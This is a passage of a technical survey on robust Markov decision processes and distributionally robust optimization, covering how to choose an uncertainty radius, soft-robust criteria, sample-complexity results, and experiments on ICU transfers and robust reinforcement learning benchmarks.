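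If the prior is right, RSVF's smaller set still protects against the optimizer's curse, even though it doesn't cover all policies at once. Its probability statement is conditional on the data, so the computed values are fixed and only the true model is uncertain. A planner who doesn't trust any prior has to account for the same data having determined both the values and their limits.

A related result doesn't need a prior. *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* studies a constraint on an expected value, using uncertainty sets made up of reweighted versions of the observed data. Such a set can't contain a continuous true distribution, so its coverage probability can be zero. With a suitable radius, it can still match the guarantees of the central limit theorem in large samples.

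### Held-out and resampled data

A planner can also choose the radius by estimating how well the resulting policies perform. One method is to compute a policy for each radius from part of the records and estimate that policy's return from the held-out records. In the bootstrap, the planner draws many data sets from the records with replacement and repeats the procedure on each.

The bootstrap uses the recorded frequencies as the true probabilities, so each sample for the machine is 400 periods drawn with a breakdown rate of 1 percent. The first column below gives the regrets the bootstrap would produce, and the second gives the regrets if the true p were 0.98.

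| Radius | Most breakdowns at which the owner continues | Average regret if p is 0.99 | Average regret if p is 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 7.8 | 0.1 |

A radius of zero does best in the bootstrap because continuing is the right decision at p = 0.99, and a positive radius can only prevent it. Adding 0.005 to the estimate would reduce the average regret further, to 0.2. A radius of 0.005 has a lower average regret than a radius of zero only if the owner gave p = 0.99 a probability below about one third before seeing the records.

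Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, object that these methods usually judge a radius by average performance alone. They note that a robust solution may beat the nominal one on that measure, but probably not by much. They also criticize fixed confidence levels, because a level such as 95 percent is chosen without regard to the objective and has no particular connection with good performance on new data.

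The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent ask how easily the data could distinguish the worst-case model from the estimate. Suppose an analyst sees a data set the same size as the planner's, generated by one of the two models, each equally likely, and guesses the model that makes the data more probable. The chance of a wrong guess is called the detection-error probability. If it is close to one half, the models are almost indistinguishable, and if it is close to zero, the planner would probably have noticed the difference already.

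For the machine with 400 periods of records, the detection-error probability is 32 percent at the switching radius, 20 percent at a radius of 0.01 and 12 percent at 0.015. Users of the method often aim for 10 or 20 percent, so they would choose a radius of at least 0.01 and retire the machine. With 1,600 periods, the probability at 0.01 falls to about 5 percent. Users choose an error rate instead of a radius, which is easier to interpret but still a matter of judgement.

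### What a small radius buys

*Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2017) argues for a little robustness because small steps away from the estimated best decision reduce the standard deviation of the return much more than the average. Suppose running a machine at y units above its estimated best speed gives an average return of 50 − 2y² with a standard deviation of 10 + 4y. Slowing down by 0.1 from the best speed reduces the average by 0.02, or 0.04 percent, and the standard deviation by 0.4, or 4 percent. Slowing down by 1 reduces them by 4 and 40 percent. The loss in the average grows with the square of the step because the average is flat at its maximum. The standard deviation isn't at its minimum there, so it falls in proportion to the step.

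The standard deviation matters because it measures sensitivity to model error. If good and bad outcomes are far apart, moving a little probability from one to the other changes the average a lot. The 2026 paper derives this for sets that contain every distribution q with

sum over i of p_i φ(q_i / p_i) ≤ ε

where p_i is the estimated probability of outcome i and φ is a function that penalizes departures from the estimate. For small ε, the worst-case expected cost is approximately

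expected cost + √ε × √(2/φ''(1)) × standard deviation of the cost

The derivation requires φ to be strictly convex and twice continuously differentiable, with φ(1) = φ'(1) = 0 and φ''(1) > 0. Relative entropy and the chi-square divergence can meet this condition, but total variation can't because its φ, |z − 1|, has a kink at 1. A small total-variation set instead adds a penalty proportional to the difference between the highest and lowest possible costs, regardless of the costs in between.

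Gotoh and colleagues recommend computing the decision for a range of radii, plotting expected cost against sensitivity, and choosing a point where a small increase in cost gives a large reduction in sensitivity. Increasing the radius doesn't always change the decision, however. In an inventory problem with a Wasserstein set, they find that the robust order equals the nominal one over a large range of radii, then jumps to a quantity outside the range of demand in the data.

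Their results concern problems with a single period, and the argument also requires a decision that can change gradually. The owner of the original machine gains nothing from a radius below 0.00515. If the estimate is right, the owner loses 10.3 as soon as the radius exceeds that value.

### Percentile and soft-robust criteria

A planner with a belief about the models can specify a probability of success instead of a radius. The percentile criterion chooses the policy π and the highest promise y such that

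Prob[ J(π, P) ≥ y ] ≥ α

The probability is calculated from the planner's beliefs about P. If the owner assigns probability 0.78 to p = 0.99 and 0.22 to p = 0.98, then at α = 0.9 they can promise 33.6 by continuing and 40 by retiring the machine, so they retire it. At α = 0.75, they can promise 50.3 by continuing, because the worst 25% of cases are excluded and the less favorable model has a probability of only 22%. They could still promise 50.3 if p in that model were 0.90, even though continuing would then be worth only 9.2 under that model.

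Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, object to this blindness to the worst models, and also to the criterion's neglect of average performance. Their soft-robust criterion is

(1 − λ) × average return + λ × average return over the worst 1 − α of models

The second average is the conditional value at risk, applied here to models instead of individual runs. Setting λ to zero gives the Bayesian objective. When α is 0.9, the first average for continuing is 46.5 and the second is 33.6, so the owner continues if λ is below about one half.

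They prove that this criterion is also a worst case over beliefs. The weight on each model can be multiplied by any factor from 1 − λ to (1 − α + λα)/(1 − α), as long as the weights still add up to 1. With λ at 0.5 and α at 0.9, these limits are 0.5 and 5.5. The worst case then raises the weight on p = 0.98 from 0.22 to 0.61, which lowers the value of continuing to about 40. The parameters λ and α thus act like a radius, but they limit changes to the belief and leave the candidate models unchanged.

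Finding the best soft-robust policy is NP-hard, and the best policy may have to be randomized. Lobo and colleagues propose an exact method for finding the best deterministic policy in small problems and an approximation that uses a robust MDP for larger ones.

They also prove that, on average, the actual return equals the forecast when λ is zero and is at least as high as the forecast for any other λ. Like Smith and Winkler's remedy, this removes the optimizer's curse if the prior is right. They tested this on MDPs with five states and three actions, drawing each true model from the prior and generating 100 observed transitions with a random policy. Planning with the observed frequencies consistently produced forecasts that were too high. Planning with the average of the candidate models reduced the error slightly, and averaging the returns over the models eliminated it.

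### How much data a robust policy needs

One might expect a robust policy to require more data than a nominal one. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this depends on how the planner measures distance. They assume a simulator that supplies equally many samples for every state and action, and a state-action rectangular set whose radius σ stays fixed. The goal is a policy whose worst-case return is within ε of the best possible. For total variation, the number of samples per state and action is about

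1 / ( (1 − gamma)² ε² ) × min( 1/(1 − gamma), 1/σ )

leaving out constants and logarithms. They also prove that no method can need substantially fewer in the hardest problems. With gamma at 0.99 and ε at 1, the formulas give:

| Objective | Samples per state and action |
|---|---|
| Return under the sampled model | 1,000,000 |
| Worst case, total variation up to 0.01 | 1,000,000 |
| Worst case, total variation of 0.1 | 100,000 |
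| Worst case, total variation of 0.5 | 20,000 |
| Worst case, chi-square radius of 1 | 100,000,000 |

A large total-variation radius reduces the need for data because nature can always move probability σ to the worst state. Two states can then differ in value by at most about 1/σ, so an error in the estimated probabilities matters less. With the chi-square divergence, the worst case can depend on events too rare to estimate. If an outcome has an estimated probability of x, a chi-square radius of 1 lets nature raise it to

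x + √( x (1 − x) )

The worst-case probability is 0 when x is 0 and about 0.01 when x is 0.0001. A planner would need around 10,000 samples to see an outcome with probability 0.0001 even once. With gamma at 0.99, a 1 percent chance of disaster at every step can halve the return. Under total variation, the same error of 0.0001 in x changes the worst-case probability by only 0.0001.

A policy can be nearly optimal for a very wide uncertainty set but perform poorly under the true model, because the two objectives differ. The table therefore doesn't show that robust planning finds a better policy for the true system from less data.

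*Towards Minimax Optimality of Model-based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Clavier, Le Pennec and Geist, 2023) extends part of this to state-rectangular sets and to a family of distances that includes L1. When the radius is below about half of 1 − gamma, its guarantee requires no more data than the guarantee for standard planning, apart from constants and logarithms. For larger radii, it requires more data by a factor of 1/(1 − gamma). Shi and colleagues show that this extra factor is unnecessary for total variation with state-action rectangular sets.

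In *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, Yang, Chen and Chi (2026) also identify a radius below which standard planning is robust enough. They study the long-run average reward per step with total-variation sets, and assume that every policy leads to the same set of recurring states from any start. Let H be the bias span, which measures how much more total reward the best starting state brings than the worst, relative to the long-run average. If the radius σ times H is no larger than the loss ε that the planner can tolerate, up to a constant factor, the standard solution is within that tolerance of the best worst-case average. For example, if H is 20 and σ is 0.001, the loss is on the order of 0.02 per step. A planner who needs greater accuracy has to solve the robust problem, and the amount of data required includes an extra term proportional to σ times the square of the bias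 span under the robust model.

### Error that more data does not remove

Shi and colleagues keep the radius fixed as the data accumulate, which suits a planner who expects the policy to run in a different environment from the one that supplied the data. A confidence region shrinks with more data but covers only sampling error, so a planner who thinks the environment may also have changed can add a second allowance:

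radius = allowance for sampling error + allowance for change

This is enough because the distance from the estimate to the new model is at most the distance from the estimate to the old model plus the distance from the old model to the new one. Ramani's bound on the loss has the same two parts.

Suppose a new supplier's bearings could lower the machine's p by up to 0.003. Using two standard errors for sampling, and assuming the estimate stays at 0.99, the radii are:

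| Periods of old records | Sampling | Change | Total radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.013 |
| 1,600 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| 40,000 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

The robust policy now continues only if the records cover at least about 8,600 periods, compared with 1,500 if nothing has changed. If the new bearings could lower p by 0.006, it would retire the machine no matter how long the old records were.

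Held-out data and bootstrap samples from the old environment can't show how large the allowance for change should be. The owner could look at how much the breakdown rate varied among earlier suppliers, or run the new bearings for a while and start a new set of records. If neither is possible, the owner can use the switching radius to ask an engineer a specific question. With abundant old records and an estimated breakdown rate of 1 percent, the question is whether the new bearings could fail at least 50 percent more often than the old ones, since retiring the machine is right only if they could.

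## Experiments comparing robust and standard policies

The machine's owner can calculate each policy's regret because only one number is uncertain. In larger problems, researchers usually have to compare policies by experiment, and which policy performs better depends largely on the size of the model error they test.

### Transferring patients to intensive care

A hospital deciding when to move a patient from an ordinary ward to intensive care has a choice much like the owner's. Moving the patient early has a fairly predictable result, while the result of waiting depends on transition probabilities that the hospital has to estimate. Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2020) studied this choice in *Robust Policies for Proactive ICU Transfers*, using records from 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California. They narrowed 296,381 hospitalizations to 174,632, mainly by limiting the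 study to medical patients who had arrived through the emergency department.

The hospitals' software updates each patient's risk score every six hours, and the researchers sorted these scores into ten levels of severity. In their MDP, a patient on the ward can move to another level, recover, die or "crash", meaning they need an emergency transfer to intensive care. The only decision is whether to transfer the patient before a crash. The researchers chose the rewards themselves, with the highest for recovery on the ward, a lower one for recovery after an early transfer because it uses an intensive-care bed, and a lower one still for recovery after a crash.

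Under conditions that hold for these data, the nominal and robust policies each transfer every patient at or above a threshold level. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that the robust threshold is never higher than the nominal one, because robust planning lowers the value of waiting but not the value of an early transfer, which has the same reward under every model in the set. In the hospital data, the nominal threshold was level 6 and the robust threshold was level 5. Level 5 is common, so the lower threshold raised the share of patients transferred early from 10.2 to 27.1 percent.

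The researchers tried three uncertainty sets, all based on 95 percent confidence intervals. Each interval extends 0.0004 to 0.0047 below the estimated probability, depending on the severity level, and twice as far above it. One set is state-action rectangular, and the other two are a narrow and a wider factor model. In their earlier simulations, Goyal and Grand-Clement had taken the factors as given, but here the researchers computed them from the records. They used eight factors, the smallest number that kept every probability inside its confidence interval. The robust threshold was level 5 for all three sets.

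They then simulated a whole hospital with a limited number of intensive-care beds. They tested each threshold with the estimated transition table, with 20 tables drawn at random from the confidence intervals, and with the table that was worst for that threshold in the single-patient model. Compared with the estimated table, the relative changes were:

| Transition table | Mortality | Length of stay |
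|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.8% on average, 8.8% at most | 0.3% to 1.0% on average |
| Worst case, narrow factor set | 18% to 23% higher | Up to 2.5% higher |
| Worst case, wider factor set or rectangular set | 40% to 50% higher | Up to 5% higher |

Such small errors can have large effects because death on the ward is rare. Patients who never enter intensive care stay for 81 hours on average, or about 13 six-hour periods, and 2.5 percent of them die. Within the narrow set, the chance of death can rise by up to 0.0008 per period, which adds up to about one percentage point over the stay. Random errors do less damage because some raise the risk and others lower it.

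However, these figures measure how much worse a given policy can perform, not how much a hospital gains by choosing the robust one. Mortality rose by similar proportions at every threshold. Lowering the threshold generally reduces mortality and fills more beds even if the estimate is right, so the robust policy's lower mortality is not evidence that it handles model error better. Whether the lower mortality justifies filling more beds depends on the rewards, and Grand-Clément and colleagues acknowledge that both thresholds are highly sensitive to them.

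Caution can also favor fewer transfers. Suppose the hospital wants to minimize mortality while keeping average intensive care occupancy below 72 percent. Using the estimate, it would choose a threshold of 5, but occupancy could then reach 74.0 percent in the worst case over the narrow set. If it applied the limit to the worst case, it would choose 6, with an occupancy of 71.9 percent. For a manager worried about running out of beds, the robust policy for the single patient is therefore the less cautious one.

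The researchers prefer the factor models because the rectangular set gave odd results, such as worst cases in which transferring more of the sickest patients reduced the occupancy of intensive care. They attribute the difference between the two to the links between severity levels. But the links alone can't have made the worst case milder in the single-patient model, because its rewards depend only on the state and the theorem on factor models in Grand-Clément's 2026 notes therefore applies. The sets must also differ in the transition probabilities they allow for each severity level.

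Mortality on the ward was 1.93 percent in the simulation and 2.2 percent in the records, which also suggests an error that none of these sets was built to cover. This relative gap of 12 percent is larger than the change in hospital mortality under any of the 20 random tables.

### Where the robust policy overtakes the standard one

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, trained policies by trial and error in one environment and tested them in another. Their simplest comparison uses an MDP with three steps and five actions, numbered 0 to 4. From the starting state, action a leads to a good state with probability 0.5 − a/10, to a dead end with probability 0.1, and otherwise to an intermediate state. The good state gives a reward of 1 in each of the two remaining steps. In every state except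 the good state and the dead end, action a gives an immediate reward of a/20. Higher-numbered actions therefore give a slightly larger guaranteed reward but make the good state less likely.

In the test environment, a fraction q of the probability of reaching the good state went to the dead end instead. The robust programs used several kinds of uncertainty set and penalty. The total-variation set had a radius of 0.5, so nature could redirect up to half the probability at every step. The non-robust program used the same algorithm with a penalty so large that it effectively planned only for the training environment. Each program learned from 1,000 runs of the task, and He and colleagues repeated the experiment 20 times. Every robust policy beat the non-robust one when q was above 0.6.

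The MDP is small enough to check the returns by hand. The nominal policy starts with action 0 and has a return of 1.112 − q. The robust policy for the total-variation set starts with action 4 and has a return of 0.624 − 0.2q.

| q | Probability redirected after action 0 | Nominal return | Robust return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.11 | 0.62 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.09 | 0.62 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
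| 0.61 | 0.305 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.42 |

The robust policy earns 44 percent less than the nominal policy if the training model is right, and it earns more only when the test redirects more than about 0.3 of the probability. Sampling error would almost never be that large. After 100 observations of action 0, the estimated chance of reaching the good state has a standard error of 0.05, so a shift of 0.3 is six standard errors. Even if every q from 0 to 1 were equally likely, the nominal policy would earn more on average, 0.61 compared with 0.52.

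Most of this loss comes from setting the radius to 0.5. With a total-variation radius below about 0.36, the robust policy also starts with action 0, so it is the same as the nominal policy and there is no loss. A planner who set the radius to match an expected error of a few percentage points would therefore have gotten the same policy from either formulation.

He and colleagues also used Frozen Lake, a standard test in which a program must cross a grid of ice to a goal without falling into holes. In training, the program moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.9 and slips to each side with probability 0.05. In the tests, the environment reverses the chosen direction with a probability between 0 and 0.3. The robust policies did better than the non-robust one in most of them.

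A reversal probability of 0.3 redirects up to 0.27 of a move's probability. The total-variation set had a radius of 0.15, which covers reversal probabilities up to about 0.17, so the harder tests were outside the set. This makes the experiment a better test than one that draws every error from the set used in training. But part of the robust policies' lead may come from differences in how well the programs learned the task. The goal is hard to find within 1,000 runs, and the researchers tuned both the amount of robustness and the exploration bonus for the robust programs, but only the exploration bonus for the non-robust one.

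The remaining experiment by He and colleagues shows a difficulty with learning a robust policy from the original environment. The program has to find the best of ten actions in a state that is rare in training but common in the worst case. If the state comes up in 1 percent of training runs, the program sees it about 10 times in 1,000 runs. The worst model within a total-variation radius of one third raises that share to 34 percent. A wrong action in this state therefore lowers the reward by an average of 0.11 in the worst case, compared with 0.003 in training. A robust objective gives the state more weight, but the program still needs data from it to find the best action. The learned policy fell further short of the optimum as the state was made rarer in training.

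### A benchmark of 20 learning algorithms

The broadest comparison so far is a benchmark by Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*. They tested 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms on simulated walking robots, robot arms and hands, mazes and vehicles, with 220 altered versions of the tasks in all. They scored performance on a scale where 0 is usually the level of a random policy and 100 is that of an expert or another strong reference. They trained each algorithm five times and ran each trained policy for 20 episodes per setting.

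The alterations have four levels. For the walking robots, the mildest level changes gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10 percent, and the strongest by 40 percent. The levels are not comparable across tasks. In one maze, even the mildest motor change cuts strength by 60 percent.

Scores fell for both groups as the alterations grew, and the robust algorithms' average lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the strongest. If robustness lowered performance in the original task and helped only when the model was wrong, the robust group should have started behind or only slightly ahead, and gained ground as the error grew. The shrinking lead suggests instead that some of the robust algorithms were simply better at the tasks. The 220 settings leave out the unaltered tasks, so these averages do not show how much robustness lowers performance when the model is right.

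Most of the robust algorithms extend a standard one, called the base algorithm, so Chen and colleagues also compare each robust algorithm with its base. The online algorithms in this table learn by interacting with the simulator, unlike the offline ones.

| Type of robust algorithm | Gain over its own base algorithm | Gain over the average of all six standard algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Online, with a modified learning rule | 5.5 | 9.5 |
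| Online, with a modified training environment | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| Offline, with a modified learning rule | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Offline, with modified data | −0.1 | 7.6 |
| Offline, with a generative model | 2.5 | 9.8 |

The gain over the base algorithm is smaller than the gain over all six standard algorithms in four of the five groups, and its 95 percent interval includes zero in the last two groups. The comparison with all six also mixes different kinds of task, because six of the 14 robust algorithms learned online, compared with two of the six standard ones, and the online and offline tasks were not the same. This difference in tasks could make the group averages differ even if robustness had no effect.

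Even the comparison with the base algorithm is not always equal, because two of the three algorithms in the first row trained for about 5 million steps, while their base algorithm trained for 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept the original developers' training budgets. This makes the results easier to compare with earlier work, but the extra training could account for part of the gain.

The benchmark tests robust MDPs even less directly, because many of its algorithms do not solve one. Eight of the 14 are meant for changes in the dynamics, and the other six for disturbed observations or misleading correlations. The most successful algorithm under changed dynamics used domain randomization, which draws new physical parameters for each training episode and learns a policy that does well on average over them. This objective is closer to the Bayesian one than to max-min. For the walking robots,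 the algorithm varied each parameter by up to 10 percent either way, so the mildest tests were at the edge of its training range and the rest were outside it.

RFQI is the algorithm closest to a robust MDP, since its Bellman update uses the worst case over a total-variation set. It had no matching base algorithm, so it is not in the comparison with base algorithms. RAMBO trains against an adversarial model of the dynamics, but Chen and colleagues set the adversary's weight to zero on one of the three walking robots.

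The experiments also covered 44 settings on a one-legged robot, changing one part of the system at a time. The kind of error an algorithm was designed for did not reliably predict where it did best. For example, an algorithm designed for disturbed observations also led when the disturbance affected the robot's actions. When several parts changed at once, the strongest online and offline algorithms both scored less than half of what they had scored on the unaltered task.

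The benchmark is a good reason for someone training a robot to try several of these algorithms, including domain randomization. It is much less useful to a planner with a transition table, because the 5 to 10 points could come from planning for the worst case but also from the base algorithm, the training time or the choice of tasks.

### Comparing the results

Only the three-step MDP shows a clear crossing point, with the nominal policy better when the error is small and the robust policy better when it is large. Dean's group had found the same pattern in control. The hospital study doesn't show at what error the robust threshold would become the better choice, because it took its worst cases from the uncertainty sets and each threshold had its own worst transition table. In the benchmark, the robust group did better on average at every level, so there was no crossing point.

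The drawbacks of robustness also differ between the experiments. In the three-step MDP, the robust policy gives up 0.49 of a possible 1.11. In the hospital, its main drawback is the beds needed to transfer another 17 percent of patients early. Grand-Clément and colleagues advise hospitals with uncertain data to be "slightly more aggressive" about transfers, but their robust policy transfers more than two and a half times as many patients early as the nominal one.

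These experiments therefore provide fairly good evidence that robust methods can help when the dynamics change a lot, but little evidence about whether they help when a planner's estimate is off by one or two percentage points. The hospital study does use errors that small, but its most damaging tables combine many of them in the same harmful direction, and its random tables changed mortality much less.

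### What a fair test of small errors would need

A fair test would start from a known true model and generate as much data from it as a planner would realistically have. Both planners would use the same estimate and algorithm, differing only in the radius of the uncertainty set. The robust planner would set its radius from the data, before seeing any test results. The experimenter would then compute each policy's regret under the true model and repeat the process for many data sets and several true models.

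The machine is simple enough for such a test. Adding true breakdown rates of 0.5 and 1.5 percent to the earlier bootstrap example, with its 400 periods of records, gives these average regrets:

| Radius | Rate 0.5% | Rate 1% | Rate 1.5% | Rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.005 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 8.7 | 7.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If the four rates are equally likely, the overall averages are 0.8, 1.5 and 4.2, so the nominal policy does best. But the order reverses at a rate of 2 percent, which can't be seen from a single average. Reporting results for each true model lets readers judge for themselves which models are likely. The experimenter should also report how often the two policies differ, because if they nearly always agree, the comparison provides little information about either.

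Simulation noise can hide small differences in return. In the three-step MDP, redirecting 0.01 of the probability changes the nominal return by 0.02, while an average over 500 runs has a standard error of about 0.04. If the transition table is small, the experimenter can avoid this noise by calculating returns exactly. Programs that learn with neural networks need many more training runs. Their robust and standard versions should have the same base algorithm, training time and opportunity for tuning, so that they differ only in how they handle uncertainty. Ni and colleagues made a similar comparison when they added penalties to NEUBAY.

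A model can be slightly wrong for reasons other than sampling error. A second round of tests could let the true probabilities drift after data collection, or hide a state that affects them, without enlarging the robust planner's uncertainty set. Switching to bearings from a new supplier would be one such test.
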